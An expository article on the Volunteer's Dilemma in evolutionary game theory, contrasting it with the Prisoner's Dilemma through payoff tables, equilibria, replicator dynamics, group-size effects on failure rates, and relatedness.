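# The Volunteer's Dilemma in Evolutionary Game Theory and How It Differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma

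## The two games and the payoff that separates them

The Volunteer's Dilemma is a game-theoretic model of situations in which one individual's costly act is enough to benefit a whole group. For example, when the electricity fails in a street, the power company will send a crew as soon as one resident reports the fault, and further calls add nothing. Calling takes a little time and trouble, so each resident would rather a neighbour did it, but if they all leave it to a neighbour, the power stays off. Biologists apply the same model to animals and microbes. One animal's alarm call, for instance, can warn its whole group of a predator but may draw the attack to the caller.

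The Prisoner's Dilemma, the most famous game about cooperation, also gives each player a reason to leave the costly act to the other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, leaving it to the other is the better choice whatever the other does. In the simplest setting, natural selection therefore removes cooperators from a population that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, while volunteers and non-volunteers coexist in one that plays the Volunteer's Dilemma. With two players, a single payoff accounts for the difference.

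### Definitions and payoffs

The sociologist Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, presented the game as a kind of social trap in which everyone is more tempted to free-ride than to volunteer, but all lose if everyone free-rides. He connected it with "diffusion of responsibility", social psychologists' term for bystanders at an emergency each leaving it to the others to help. Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, restated the rules in full. Each of n players decides, without coordinating, whether to volunteer at a cost c. If at least one player volunteers, everyone receives the benefit b, including the volunteers. Each volunteer bears the full cost c, no matter how many others volunteer. If nobody volunteers, everyone gets zero. Because the benefit exceeds the cost (b > c > 0), a player is better off volunteering if nobody else does.

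The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) opens with the story that gives the game its name, in which two robbers are held in separate cells. If one confesses while the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, their punishment is lighter than that. Each robber therefore does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but when both confess they are worse off than if both had stayed silent.

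Like the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Volunteer's Dilemma has a prison story. *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group* (Archetti, 2009) retells a version in which every member of a group faces ten years in jail unless at least one of them confesses. Whoever confesses serves one year, and the others go free. Confessing is a sacrifice that helps everyone else, and it is worth making only if nobody else will.

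Evolutionary theorists mostly work with a simplified Prisoner's Dilemma called the donation game. Duong and Han (2021) use its standard form in *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations*. A cooperator gives up c to provide the other player with a larger benefit, b, and gains nothing from its own act. A defector gives up nothing and provides nothing.

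Let b = 10 and c = 3. The tables give the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

**Donation game**

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 7 | −3 |
| Defect | 10 | 0 |

**Volunteer's Dilemma, two players**

| | Other volunteers | Other does not |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | 7 | 7 |
| Do not volunteer | 10 | 0 |

Three of the four cells are identical in the two games. Only the payoff to a player who acts alone differs, at −c (−3) in the donation game and b − c (7) in the Volunteer's Dilemma, because donating benefits only the other player while volunteering benefits both.

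The two 7s in the top left corners arise differently, though. Two donors each give up 3 and receive the other's gift of 10. Two volunteers each give up 3 to produce a good that either could have produced alone, so one contribution is wasted. In the donation game, the pair earns a total of 14 if both cooperate and 7 if only one does. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, it earns 14 if both volunteer and 17 if only one does. The group therefore does best when everyone cooperates in the donation game, but when only one player volunteers in the Volunteer's Dilemma.

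### Why the changed cell removes the dominant strategy

A dominant strategy does better than the alternatives no matter what the other players choose. Defection is dominant in the donation game because it earns c more than cooperation whether the other player cooperates (10 against 7) or defects (0 against −3). In the Volunteer's Dilemma, holding back earns more than volunteering if the other player volunteers (10 against 7) but less if the other player doesn't (0 against 7), so the best choice is to do the opposite of what the other player does. Diekmann singled out the lack of a dominant strategy as the feature that sets his game apart from other social traps.

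Where no strategy is dominant, game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The donation game has just one, mutual defection. The two-player Volunteer's Dilemma has two in which only one player volunteers. In each, the volunteer's payoff would fall from 7 to 0 if they stopped volunteering, and the other player's would fall from 10 to 7 if they volunteered too. A group of n players has n such equilibria, one for each possible volunteer, and the rules of the game don't determine who volunteers. Raub (2022), in *Conceptualizing ‘Cooperation’ and ‘Defection’ in the Volunteer’s Dilemma*, points out that these equilibria leave the players with a bargaining problem, since everyone prefers those in which somebody else volunteers.

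There is one more equilibrium, in which both players use the same mixed strategy, meaning that each chooses at random with fixed probabilities. If the other player volunteers with probability p, volunteering earns 7 for certain and holding back earns 10p on average. These are equal when p = 0.7, so if both players volunteer 70 per cent of the time, neither can do better by changing strategy. Each player then earns 7 on average, no more than they could get for certain by always volunteering, and nobody volunteers in 9 per cent of rounds (0.3 × 0.3).

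### The link to Chicken

These incentives are the same as in Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Biologists know the game better as hawk-dove or snowdrift. Archetti illustrates the connection with two animals that both spot an approaching predator. An alarm call from either would spoil the ambush, but each would rather the other called. The worst outcome is that neither calls. His payoffs are 1 for an animal that lets the other call, 1 − c for a caller, and 1 − a for both if neither calls, where a is the damage from the attack. With his values a = 1 and c = 0.3, these are 1, 0.7 and 0, which are the payoffs in the table above divided by ten. His a therefore corresponds to b.

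In the standard notation for two-player games, T (temptation) is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R (reward) is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P (penalty) is the payoff for mutual defection, and S is the payoff for cooperating alone. The Prisoner's Dilemma has the order T > R > P > S. Chicken has T > R > S > P, so giving way alone is better than a collision. *Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer’s Dilemma*, a psychological study, needs only T > R > P, because a volunteer gets R whatever the other player does. S therefore equals R, which puts the two-player Volunteer's Dilemma on the border of Chicken.

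Hawk-dove is a more typical member of the family. Two animals compete for a resource; a Hawk fights until it wins or suffers an injury, and a Dove retreats if attacked. Two Doves share the resource, but a Dove that meets a Hawk gets nothing, so S is lower than R. What hawk-dove and the Volunteer's Dilemma have in common is the pattern of best replies, not every number in the table. (According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), hawk-dove has no equilibrium in pure, that is non-random, strategies. This is true only of equilibria in which both players do the same thing. One Hawk facing one Dove is an equilibrium, just as one volunteer facing one non-volunteer is.)

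### From choices to evolution

Evolutionary game theory can be applied to organisms such as yeast, which do not work out best replies. It makes two additions to game theory, which Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010) identify in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*: a population of players, and the interpretation of payoff as fitness, so that individuals with higher payoffs leave more offspring. Among people, others may imitate them more often instead. A strategy is then a behaviour that individuals inherit or copy.

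The replicator equation turns this into a rate of change. If a fraction xᵢ of the population uses strategy i, with fitness fᵢ, and the average fitness of the population is f̄, then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

Strategies spread if they earn more than the average and decline if they earn less. The equation assumes a very large population in which individuals meet at random.

In the donation game, if a fraction x of the population cooperates, cooperators earn 10x − 3 on average and defectors earn 10x. Defectors always earn 3 more, so cooperators decline from any starting point. In the two-player Volunteer's Dilemma, volunteers always earn 7, while non-volunteers earn 10x on average, where x is now the fraction of volunteers. When 20 per cent of the population volunteers, non-volunteers earn 2 and volunteering spreads. At 90 per cent, they earn 9 and volunteering declines. The population settles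 at 70 per cent, the same figure as in the mixed equilibrium, though it can now also describe a population in which 70 per cent of individuals always volunteer and the rest never do.

An older approach to the same question is to find which strategies can persist once they are common. The biologist John Maynard Smith called a strategy evolutionarily stable if a population that uses it can resist invasion by any rare mutant. First, no mutant may earn more against the resident strategy than residents earn against each other. Second, if a mutant earns exactly as much, the resident must earn more against the mutant than the mutant earns against itself.

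Defection in the donation game meets the first condition, because a cooperator among defectors earns −3 while the defectors earn 0. Volunteering with probability 0.7 only ties on the first condition, since every strategy earns 7 against it, so its stability depends on the second. A mutant that never volunteers earns 0 against its own kind, where a resident would earn 4.9, and one that always volunteers earns 7 against its own kind, where a resident would earn 7.9. In general, against a mutant that volunteers with probability q, a resident earns 10(0.7 − q)² more than the mutant does, which is positive for every q except 0.7. Neither pure strategy in the volunteer's dilemma is evolutionarily stable, because a lone volunteer among non-volunteers earns 7 to their 0, and a lone non-volunteer among volunteers earns 10 to their 7.

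### Comparing groups with groups

Comparisons between the two games often vary both the number of players and the payoffs, because the Prisoner's Dilemma has two players and the Volunteer's Dilemma usually has many. This makes it easy to mistake an effect of the payoffs for an effect of group size. Comparing the Volunteer's Dilemma with a multiplayer Prisoner's Dilemma avoids this problem.

The usual n-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma is the linear public goods game. Each of n players either contributes money to a common pool or keeps it. The pool then grows by a factor greater than 1 but less than n, and all players share it equally, whether or not they contributed. The group gains from each contribution because the factor is greater than 1, but each contribution returns less to the contributor than they paid in because the factor is less than n. With two players, this is a form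 of the donation game. If one player contributes 13 and the pool grows to 20, each player receives 10, leaving the contributor 3 worse off and the other player 10 better off.

With five players, a contribution of 3 and a multiplier of 10/3, each contribution grows to 10 and adds 2 to every player's payoff. The table compares this game with a five-player Volunteer's Dilemma with b = 10 and c = 3.

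| Number of *other* players who contribute or volunteer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear game: contribute | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Linear game: do not contribute | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma: volunteer | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma: do not volunteer | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The two games have the same group size, individual cost, and payoffs when everybody acts (7 each) or nobody does (0 each). In the linear game, contributing always leaves a player 1 worse off than holding back, so defection is dominant at any group size. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, a player gains 7 by acting if nobody else does and loses 3 if anybody else does. *Coopshift (2026)*, a study of cooperation among AI language models, also holds group size fixed, using three-player versions of the donation game and the Volunteer's Dilemma. In its donation game, defecting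 always yields c more than cooperating, while the pure equilibria of its Volunteer's Dilemma have exactly one volunteer.

Five animals might play Chicken in pairs, each against the other four in turn, or all five might depend on one shared good. The Volunteer's Dilemma describes only the second case. Archetti argues in a companion paper, *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict*, that biologists mislabelled several cases by overlooking this distinction. For example, earlier researchers had described yeast's secretion of invertase, a sugar-splitting enzyme that also benefits neighbouring cells, as a snowdrift game. Archetti is surely right that the interaction is collective, but it is less clear that one cell's output is ever enough for a whole group, as the basic Volunteer's Dilemma requires. He accepts that a benefit that rises smoothly with the number of volunteers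 would be more realistic, but reports that it changes his results little.

The same paper challenges the "tragedy of the commons", Garrett Hardin's account of herders who ruin a shared pasture because each always gains by adding another animal. Archetti imagines ten herders with ten cows each and a pasture that collapses if all 100 cows graze. Every herder can safely graze nine. If losing the pasture is worse than forgoing one cow, a herder gains by grazing the tenth only if at least one other herder holds a cow back. Under these assumptions the herders face a Volunteer's Dilemma, and it does not follow that everyone always adds another cow.

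### Differences in naming

Much of the literature calls volunteering "cooperation" and not volunteering "defection". Raub objects that these labels fit badly. By his definition, players cooperate when their combined choices improve on the outcome of rational play and no player could be made better off without making another worse off. An outcome with exactly one volunteer meets this definition, even though everyone else does not volunteer. Whether not volunteering counts as "defection" therefore depends on what the others do, a problem that never arises in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The terms "volunteer" and "non-volunteer" avoid this problem, although Archetti notes that Hauert and colleagues used "volunteer" differently in 2002, for public goods games in which taking part is optional.

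"Snowdrift" usually implies that cooperators split the cost, as in *Cooperation in Networks Where the Learning Environment Differs from the Interaction Environment*, whereas in the standard volunteer's dilemma every volunteer bears the full cost. With b = 10 and c = 3, splitting the cost gives two cooperators 8.5 each instead of 7, while a lone cooperator still earns 7. Weesie and Franzen's *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma* extends cost splitting to groups.

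Some authors also use "Volunteer's Dilemma" for games that need several volunteers. Stacey (2015), in *Multiscale Structure in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics*, uses it for a game in which nobody benefits unless every member of the group volunteers, as when three flatmates have a piano to move. In this game, which he notes is also called an n-player stag hunt, a player gains by volunteering only if everyone else volunteers, whereas in Diekmann's game a player gains by volunteering only if nobody else does. Stacey derives a condition on b/c under which a population of volunteers can keep out slackers, but it does not apply to Diekmann's game, where a rare non-volunteer among volunteers always gets a higher payoff than they do.

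## When volunteering evolves in a large, randomly mixed population

If the benefit b is 10 and the cost of volunteering c is 3, a population that plays the two-player Volunteer's Dilemma settles at 70 per cent volunteers. The share falls to about 12.5 per cent in groups of ten and about 2.4 per cent in groups of fifty, but volunteers never disappear as long as the benefit exceeds the cost. These figures come from comparing what volunteers and non-volunteers earn in groups that form at random. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the same comparison shows that cooperators die out.

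### Finding the stable mixture

Let q be the share of non-volunteers in a very large population. Groups of n form at random, so each of a player's n − 1 co-players is a non-volunteer with probability q, whatever the player's own strategy. The probability that none of them volunteers is therefore q^(n−1).

A volunteer earns b − c for certain. A non-volunteer earns b if at least one co-player volunteers and zero otherwise, which comes to b(1 − q^(n−1)) on average. Subtracting one from the other gives the advantage of volunteering:

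(b − c) − b(1 − q^(n−1)) = b·q^(n−1) − c.

Volunteering costs c every time, but it gains the volunteer b only on the occasions when nobody else would have acted. It therefore pays when b·q^(n−1) is greater than c. With only two strategies, the replicator equation becomes

dq/dt = q(1 − q)(c − b·q^(n−1)).

The product q(1 − q) is positive whenever both types exist, so the sign of the last bracket determines whether non-volunteers spread or decline.

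When almost nobody volunteers, q is close to 1 and the bracket is close to c − b. If b is greater than c, this is negative and rare volunteers invade. Group size doesn't affect this condition, because a rare volunteer almost never has another volunteer in its group.

When almost everybody volunteers, q is close to 0 and the bracket is close to c, which is positive. Rare non-volunteers therefore always invade, however large b/c is, because they receive b without incurring c.

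Since each type spreads when it is rare, the population settles in between. The bracket is zero when q^(n−1) = c/b, which gives the share of non-volunteers in the mixed equilibrium:

q* = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).

If q is above q*, volunteers earn more and q falls. If q is below q*, non-volunteers earn more and q rises. Any population that starts with both types therefore ends up at q*. In groups of ten with b = 10 and c = 3, q* is about 0.875 and volunteers always earn 7. When only 1 per cent of the population volunteers, non-volunteers average 0.9, so volunteering spreads. When half the population volunteers, non-volunteers average 9.98, so volunteering declines.

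Volunteers can spread even though a volunteer always earns c less than the non-volunteers in its own group. A lone volunteer in a group of ten earns 7, while its nine companions earn 10 each. But when volunteers are rare, nearly all non-volunteers are in other groups, where nobody volunteers and everybody earns zero, so the average payoff for non-volunteers is far below 7. This argument applies only to populations with many groups. Small populations, which a later section covers, can behave differently.

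If b is less than c, a volunteer loses by acting even when nobody else will, and volunteering dies out. This can happen even when the group as a whole would gain. In a group of ten with b = 2 and c = 3, a lone volunteer gives every member 2, or 20 in total, but ends up 1 worse off than if it had done nothing. Selection can favour such an act only under additional conditions, such as relatedness between group members.

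Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013), in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*, proved a general rule that gives the same result without solving for q*. The rule uses a list of what a player gains by volunteering when no co-player volunteers, when one does, when two do, and so on. For the Volunteer's Dilemma, the first entry is b − c and every later entry is −c, so the list changes sign once, from positive to negative. The average advantage of volunteering is a weighted average of these entries, and the weights depend on how common volunteers are. As volunteers become more common, this average can't change sign more often than the list does. Any game whose list starts positive and changes sign once therefore has exactly one stable mixture, and neither pure population is stable. Whether the two types coexist thus depends on the signs in the list, although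 the exact value of q* depends on the numbers.

### The same calculation for the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the donation game, defectors always earn c more than cooperators. If x is the share of cooperators, the replicator equation is therefore

dx/dt = −c·x(1 − x).

The benefit b has dropped out of the equation because whether a player receives it depends only on its partner's choice, and in a randomly mixed population cooperators and defectors are equally likely to meet a cooperator. Cooperation therefore declines whatever the ratio b/c. Raising b from 10 to 1,000 gives each recipient a hundred times the benefit but doesn't slow the loss of cooperators.

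The linear public goods game differs slightly because contributors get back part of their own contribution. Let b be the amount one contribution adds to each member's payoff, including the contributor's own. Contributing then changes a player's payoff by b − c, no matter how many others contribute. Contributors die out if b/c is below 1 and spread until everyone contributes if it is above 1. In the second case there is no dilemma, because every player gains by contributing whatever the others do. Peña and Nöldeke (2023), in *Cooperative dilemmas with binary actions and multiple players*, call a game a social dilemma only if it has an evolutionarily stable strategy that differs from the one that maximizes the average payoff. When b exceeds c in the linear game, always contributing is the evolutionarily stable strategy and also maximizes the average payoff, so the game does not meet this definition.

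The inequality b/c > 1 therefore has different consequences in the two many-player games. In the linear game, it determines whether everyone contributes or no one does. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, volunteers can enter the population when it holds, but they never fully displace free riders.

Group size also affects the two games differently. Suppose a contribution of 3 grows to 10, which the group shares equally. In a group of three, each member gets 3.33 from every contribution, which is more than the 3 contributed, so everyone ends up contributing. In a group of four, the share falls to 2.5 and contributing disappears. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, an extra member makes volunteers rarer but doesn't eliminate them.

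The next table shows how the advantage of acting over holding back changes with the share of the population that acts. The many-player games have groups of ten. In the linear game, a contribution of 3 again grows to 10, so it adds 1 to each member's payoff.

| Share of the population that acts | 1% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's Dilemma (b = 10, c = 3) | +6.1 | +0.9 | −1.7 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
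| Linear public goods game | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Donation game, in pairs (b = 10, c = 3) | −3.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |

Peña and Nöldeke describe such differences with the terms "greed" and "fear", borrowed from the literature on social dilemmas. Greed is the temptation to hold back when others act, and fear is the risk of losing by acting when others hold back. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both, while the Volunteer's Dilemma, which they classify as a many-player snowdrift game, has only greed. Greed lets non-volunteers invade a population of volunteers, and the absence of fear lets volunteers invade a population of non-volunteers.

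Biologists can also look for this difference. *Crystal toxins and the volunteer's dilemma in bacteria*, a study of toxin production, contrasts the two kinds of game: in a Volunteer's Dilemma, the success of "cheats" that make no toxin can depend on how common they are, even in a well-mixed population. The games can be told apart by whether cheats do worse than contributors once cheats are common, which happens only in the Volunteer's Dilemma. A change in the ratio of the two payoffs is not enough, because that ratio can also change with frequency in the linear game. There, the payoff difference is constant, but everyone's payoff rises as contributors become more common.

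### How common volunteers become and how often groups fail

In the Volunteer's Dilemma, cheats invade and then coexist with volunteers. Archetti therefore argues that researchers should ask how often groups end up without the good, rather than why cheats don't take over, the usual question about cooperation.

This happens when all n members are non-volunteers, which has probability q*^n. At equilibrium q*^(n−1) equals c/b, so the failure probability is c/b multiplied by one more factor of q*:

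failure probability = (c/b)·q* = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

For c/b = 0.3, this gives a failure probability of 0.09 in a pair, as before. In a group of ten, q* is 0.875 and the failure probability is 0.26. In a group of fifty, q* is 0.976 and the failure probability is 0.29. As n grows further, q* approaches 1 and the failure probability approaches c/b, or 0.3, from below.

The more individuals there are who could volunteer, the less likely it is that anyone does. At equilibrium, volunteering and holding back must earn the same. For any one member, this means the chance that all the others hold back is c/b (here 30 per cent), whatever the group's size. The group fails only if that member holds back too. In a pair, the member volunteers 70 per cent of the time, which cuts the failure rate from 30 to 9 per cent. In a group of fifty, the member volunteers 2.4 per cent of the time, which cuts it only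 to about 29 per cent.

The following table applies the two formulas to several benefit-to-cost ratios. The row for 3.33 is the running example.

| b/c | Volunteers, n = 2 | Volunteers, n = 10 | Volunteers, n = 50 | Failures, n = 2 | Failures, n = 10 | Failures, n = 50 | Failures, very large n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 83% | 90% | 91% | 91% |
| 2 | 50% | 7.4% | 1.4% | 25% | 46% | 49% | 50% |
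| 3.33 | 70% | 12.5% | 2.4% | 9% | 26% | 29% | 30% |
| 10 | 90% | 22.6% | 4.6% | 1% | 7.7% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 99% | 40.1% | 9.0% | 0.01% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1% |

Volunteering can invade in every row, but we can infer little from this about how common it becomes or how often groups get the good. At b/c = 1.1, volunteers persist, but even pairs fail five times out of six. At b/c = 100 and n = 50, groups fail less than 1 per cent of the time, although fewer than one individual in ten volunteers. A biologist who saw only the low share of volunteers in that case might wrongly conclude that cooperation had broken down.

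Because the failure probability never exceeds c/b, a high enough b/c keeps it low in groups of every size. To keep failures to 5 per cent or less, b/c must be at least about 4.5 in pairs, and 20 is enough for any n. Group size matters most among small groups. With c/b = 0.3, going from two members to ten adds 17 percentage points to the failure rate, while going from ten to fifty adds only 3.

Large groups fail more often than pairs whether the average number of volunteers per group falls or rises. In the running example, the average falls from 1.4 in pairs to about 1.2 in very large groups. At b/c = 100, it rises from just under 2 to about 4.6, yet failures become a hundred times as frequent. This happens because the number of volunteers varies much more among large groups. In a pair where each member volunteers 99 per cent of the time, the number is almost always two. In a very large group,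 each individual volunteers rarely, and about one group in a hundred has no volunteers.

Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, describe this as a paradox. A single act can serve a group of any size, so large groups ought to have an advantage, but free riding may leave them worse served than small ones. They cite Wikipedia, blood donation and the Linux operating system as cases where large groups have overcome free riding, and suggest that some people like to be the one who helps. The basic model's payoffs, b and c, don't include such a preference. In experiments, people volunteer less in larger groups, but the predicted rise in failures typically doesn't appear, according to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), an economic model of how voters acquire information.

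The group-size effect also depends on the number of volunteers needed staying the same as the group grows. *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups* (Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke, 2023) analyses a game in which the group gets the good as long as no more than a fixed number of members shirk, so each extra member adds one to the number of volunteers needed. The share of volunteers at the stable mixture then rises with group size and approaches 100 per cent. Groups may fail more or less often as they grow, depending on the cost of volunteering. However, volunteers can't spread in this game when they are rare, and the range of starting points from which a population reaches the stable mixture shrinks towards nothing as groups grow. In the basic Volunteer's Dilemma, volunteers are scarce in large groups but can always spread when rare.

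### What everyone earns and what they could earn

Volunteers always earn b − c, and at equilibrium non-volunteers earn the same on average. The average payoff is therefore b − c at every group size, or 7 in the running example.

In larger groups, each player saves on the cost of volunteering but loses the same amount on average because the good is provided less often. In pairs, the good is worth 9.1 to each player on average (10 × 0.91) and volunteering costs each player 2.1 (3 × 0.7), for an average payoff of 7. In groups of ten, the good is worth 7.38 on average and volunteering costs 0.38, so the average payoff is still 7.

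At equilibrium, nobody gains anything on average from the opportunity to free-ride, whatever the values of b and c. Diekmann called the equilibrium payoffs "very low", but that depends on those values, since b − c is 99 per cent of b when b/c is 100. When one volunteer is enough, the payoff stays at b − c regardless of group size. Peña and colleagues, in their introduction to the shirker's dilemma, list a falling payoff among the effects of group size in volunteer's dilemmas, but that applies to games that need more than one volunteer.

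The same fixed payoff limits a remedy that Archetti proposes, "brinkmanship", which is the economist Thomas Schelling's term for deliberately creating a risk to influence others. Volunteering becomes more common when failure does more damage. With c = 0.3 and groups of ten, tripling the damage from failure, a, from 1 to 3 cuts the failure rate from 26 to 7.7 per cent. But each failure then does three times as much damage, and the average payoff remains 1 − c, or 0.7. Archetti acknowledges that brinkmanship raises fitness only when the good needs more than one volunteer.

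To see how much the population loses at equilibrium, suppose that everyone followed the same rule and held back with the same probability q, chosen to make the average payoff as high as possible. Each player would get the good with probability 1 − q^n and pay for volunteering with probability 1 − q, for an average payoff of

W(q) = b(1 − q^n) − c(1 − q).

The derivative is c − nb·q^(n−1). Setting it to zero gives the best common rule:

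q = (c/(nb))^(1/(n−1)).

The only difference from q* is that nb replaces b. When nobody else acts, a volunteer gives each of the n players a benefit of b, but selection at equilibrium reflects only the b that goes to the volunteer. Peña and Nöldeke prove that, as a result, the stable share of cooperators in all many-player snowdrift games is lower than the share that would maximize the average payoff.

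For n = 10, b = 10 and c = 3, c/(nb) is 0.03 and the best q is about 0.68. Players would volunteer 32 per cent of the time instead of 12.5 per cent. Groups would fail 2 per cent of the time instead of 26, and the average payoff would be 8.83 instead of 7. The table adds two other group sizes and the average payoff if group members took turns being the only volunteer.

| Group size | Volunteering at equilibrium | Volunteering under the best common rule | Failures under the best common rule | Payoff at equilibrium | Payoff under the best common rule | Payoff with perfect turn-taking |
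|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 85% | 2.3% | 7 | 7.23 | 8.50 |
| 10 | 12.5% | 32% | 2.0% | 7 | 8.83 | 9.70 |
| 50 | 2.4% | 10% | 0.5% | 7 | 9.65 | 9.94 |

When all players follow the best common rule, larger groups fail less often and earn more. So large groups do poorly at equilibrium because of the players' incentives. Acting at random, without knowing what the others will do, also lowers payoffs, but in groups of ten it accounts for only 0.87 of the 2.7 shortfall between the equilibrium payoff and the payoff from perfect turn-taking.

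The table also shows how large groups do worse. Their members earn no less at equilibrium than members of small groups, but they fall further short of what the best common rule would give them. This gap is 0.23 in pairs, 1.83 in groups of ten and 2.65 in groups of fifty, and it approaches the full cost of volunteering, 3, as groups grow. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965, in a passage that Bergstrom and colleagues quote, that larger groups fall further short of the best supply of a collective good, and this is correct in the Volunteer's Dilemma.

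The best common rule doesn't evolve, because free riders can exploit it. In a population of ten-player groups where 32 per cent volunteer, there is a 3 per cent chance that none of a player's nine co-players volunteers. A non-volunteer therefore averages 9.7 while a volunteer earns 7, so volunteering declines to 12.5 per cent. Diekmann raises the same objection to "superrationality", the idea that players should choose whatever would be best if everyone reasoned as they do. He considers it a possible way out of the dilemma, but points out that it isn't an equilibrium, because each player would do better by leaving the superrational choice to the others.

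### Individuals who always volunteer and individuals who sometimes do

In groups of ten, as in pairs, the equilibrium can describe a population in which an eighth of individuals always volunteer or one in which everybody volunteers an eighth of the time. Peña and Nöldeke note that researchers use both interpretations of a mixed strategy, and the formulas above hold for either.

Randomly formed groups from a very large population of fixed types have the same equilibrium as groups in which everyone randomizes, because a player's payoff depends on its own act and on whether any co-player acts. In both cases, each co-player holds back with probability q, so the chance that nobody else acts is q^(n−1). Each act therefore has the same average payoff in both cases, and the payoffs from volunteering and holding back become equal at the same q*. The failure probability is also the same.

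In an intermediate population, a quarter of individuals might volunteer half the time while the others never do, which again makes the average 12.5 per cent. At that average, every strategy has an expected payoff of b − c, so selection does not favour any of these populations over the others. Selection does, however, restore the average when it shifts. If a type that volunteers less than the others becomes more common by chance, the overall share of non-volunteering rises above q*. Volunteering then has a higher expected payoff than not volunteering, and the type that volunteers less becomes less common.

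Selection may reach the equilibrium at different speeds in a population of fixed types and a population of randomizers. With fixed types, the speed depends on the mixture of types, through the factor q(1 − q) in the replicator equation. With randomizers, it depends on how much the probability of volunteering varies genetically among individuals.

In a population of fixed types, individuals also face different risks. With b = 10 and c = 3, volunteers get 7 in every round, while non-volunteers get 10 in 70 per cent of rounds and nothing in the rest. In a population of randomizers, each individual gets all three payoffs at different times. A single count of how many animals give an alarm call can't distinguish the two populations, but repeated observations of the same animals could.

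## Relatives, several required volunteers, and benefits that rise gradually

The basic Volunteer's Dilemma assumes that group members are unrelated, that one volunteer is enough, and that a second adds nothing. Many real groups break at least one of these assumptions. Animals often live among relatives, a hunt may take several hunters, and each extra cell that secretes an enzyme may add a little more of it. Relatedness makes volunteers more common, but they can persist without it. If several volunteers are needed, the game changes more, because rare volunteers can no longer spread among unrelated individuals.

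### Hamilton's rule

In the donation game, cooperation declines in a randomly mixed population whatever the ratio b/c. It can spread if cooperators meet each other more often than they would by chance, as happens when relatives interact, because they have often inherited the same genes. Relatedness, r, measures this excess. It averages 0.5 for full siblings, 0.25 for half-siblings and 0.125 for first cousins.

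If a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator's partner also cooperates with probability r + (1 − r)x, and a defector's partner cooperates with probability (1 − r)x. Cooperators therefore receive rb more than defectors on average, and they pay c. Cooperation spreads if

rb > c.

This is Hamilton's rule, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. With b = 10 and c = 3, r must exceed 0.3, so cooperation spreads among full siblings but not among half-siblings. The condition does not depend on x, so cooperators who can spread at all take over the population.

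Biologists often derive the same rule from an act's "inclusive fitness" effect, which is its effect on the actor's own payoff plus r times its effect on each relative's payoff. For a donation, this is −c + rb.

### Relatives in the Volunteer's Dilemma

Archetti applies this accounting to the Volunteer's Dilemma. An act of volunteering changes the outcome only if none of the n − 1 co-players volunteers, which has probability q^(n−1). In that case the volunteer gains b, and so does each co-player, whose gain counts r times as much. Volunteering is favoured when b·q^(n−1)·[1 + r(n − 1)] exceeds c, so the share of non-volunteers in the mixed equilibrium is

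q* = (c/(b[1 + r(n − 1)]))^(1/(n−1)).

When r = 0, this reduces to the basic formula. For groups of ten half-siblings with c/b = 0.3, the term in square brackets is 3.25, and q* falls from 0.875 to 0.767. The table gives the results for other degrees of relatedness, again with b = 10 and c = 3.

| Relatedness, n = 10 | Volunteers | Failures | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 26% | 7.00 |
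| 0.25 | 23% | 7.1% | 8.59 |
| 0.5 | 28% | 3.9% | 8.78 |
| 1 | 32% | 2.0% | 8.83 |

The last row matches the best common rule from the previous section, because at r = 1 each co-player's gain counts as much as the volunteer's own. Most of the improvement comes from the change from strangers to half-siblings.

Relatedness is necessary only when c exceeds b. The formula then gives a mixture if b[1 + r(n − 1)] is greater than c. In the earlier example of a group of ten with b = 2 and c = 3, a lone volunteer loses 1 and gives nine others 2 each, so r only has to exceed 1/18, or about 0.06, as it does for first cousins.

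The formula, however, describes genes that set a probability of volunteering, so relatives with the same gene still act independently. In randomly formed groups, randomizers and fixed types reach the same equilibrium, but among relatives they don't. A fixed volunteer always gets b − c. If c exceeds b, this payoff is negative, while a non-volunteer never gets less than zero, so no degree of relatedness can make fixed volunteers spread. Their relatives volunteer too, so several group members incur c for a good that one could provide. A gene that makes its carriers volunteer only occasionally avoids most of this duplication.

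Fixed types also benefit less from relatedness when b exceeds c. Suppose each individual has a 25 per cent chance of living in a group made up entirely of its own type, and otherwise lives in a random group. With b = 10, c = 3 and n = 10, volunteers settle at 26 per cent of the population and groups fail 22 per cent of the time, compared with 7.1 per cent for randomizers. The average payoff stays at 7, because volunteers always earn 7 and non-volunteers earn the same at equilibrium. If the chance of living with one's own type rises above 30 per cent, volunteers take over and everyone still earns 7.

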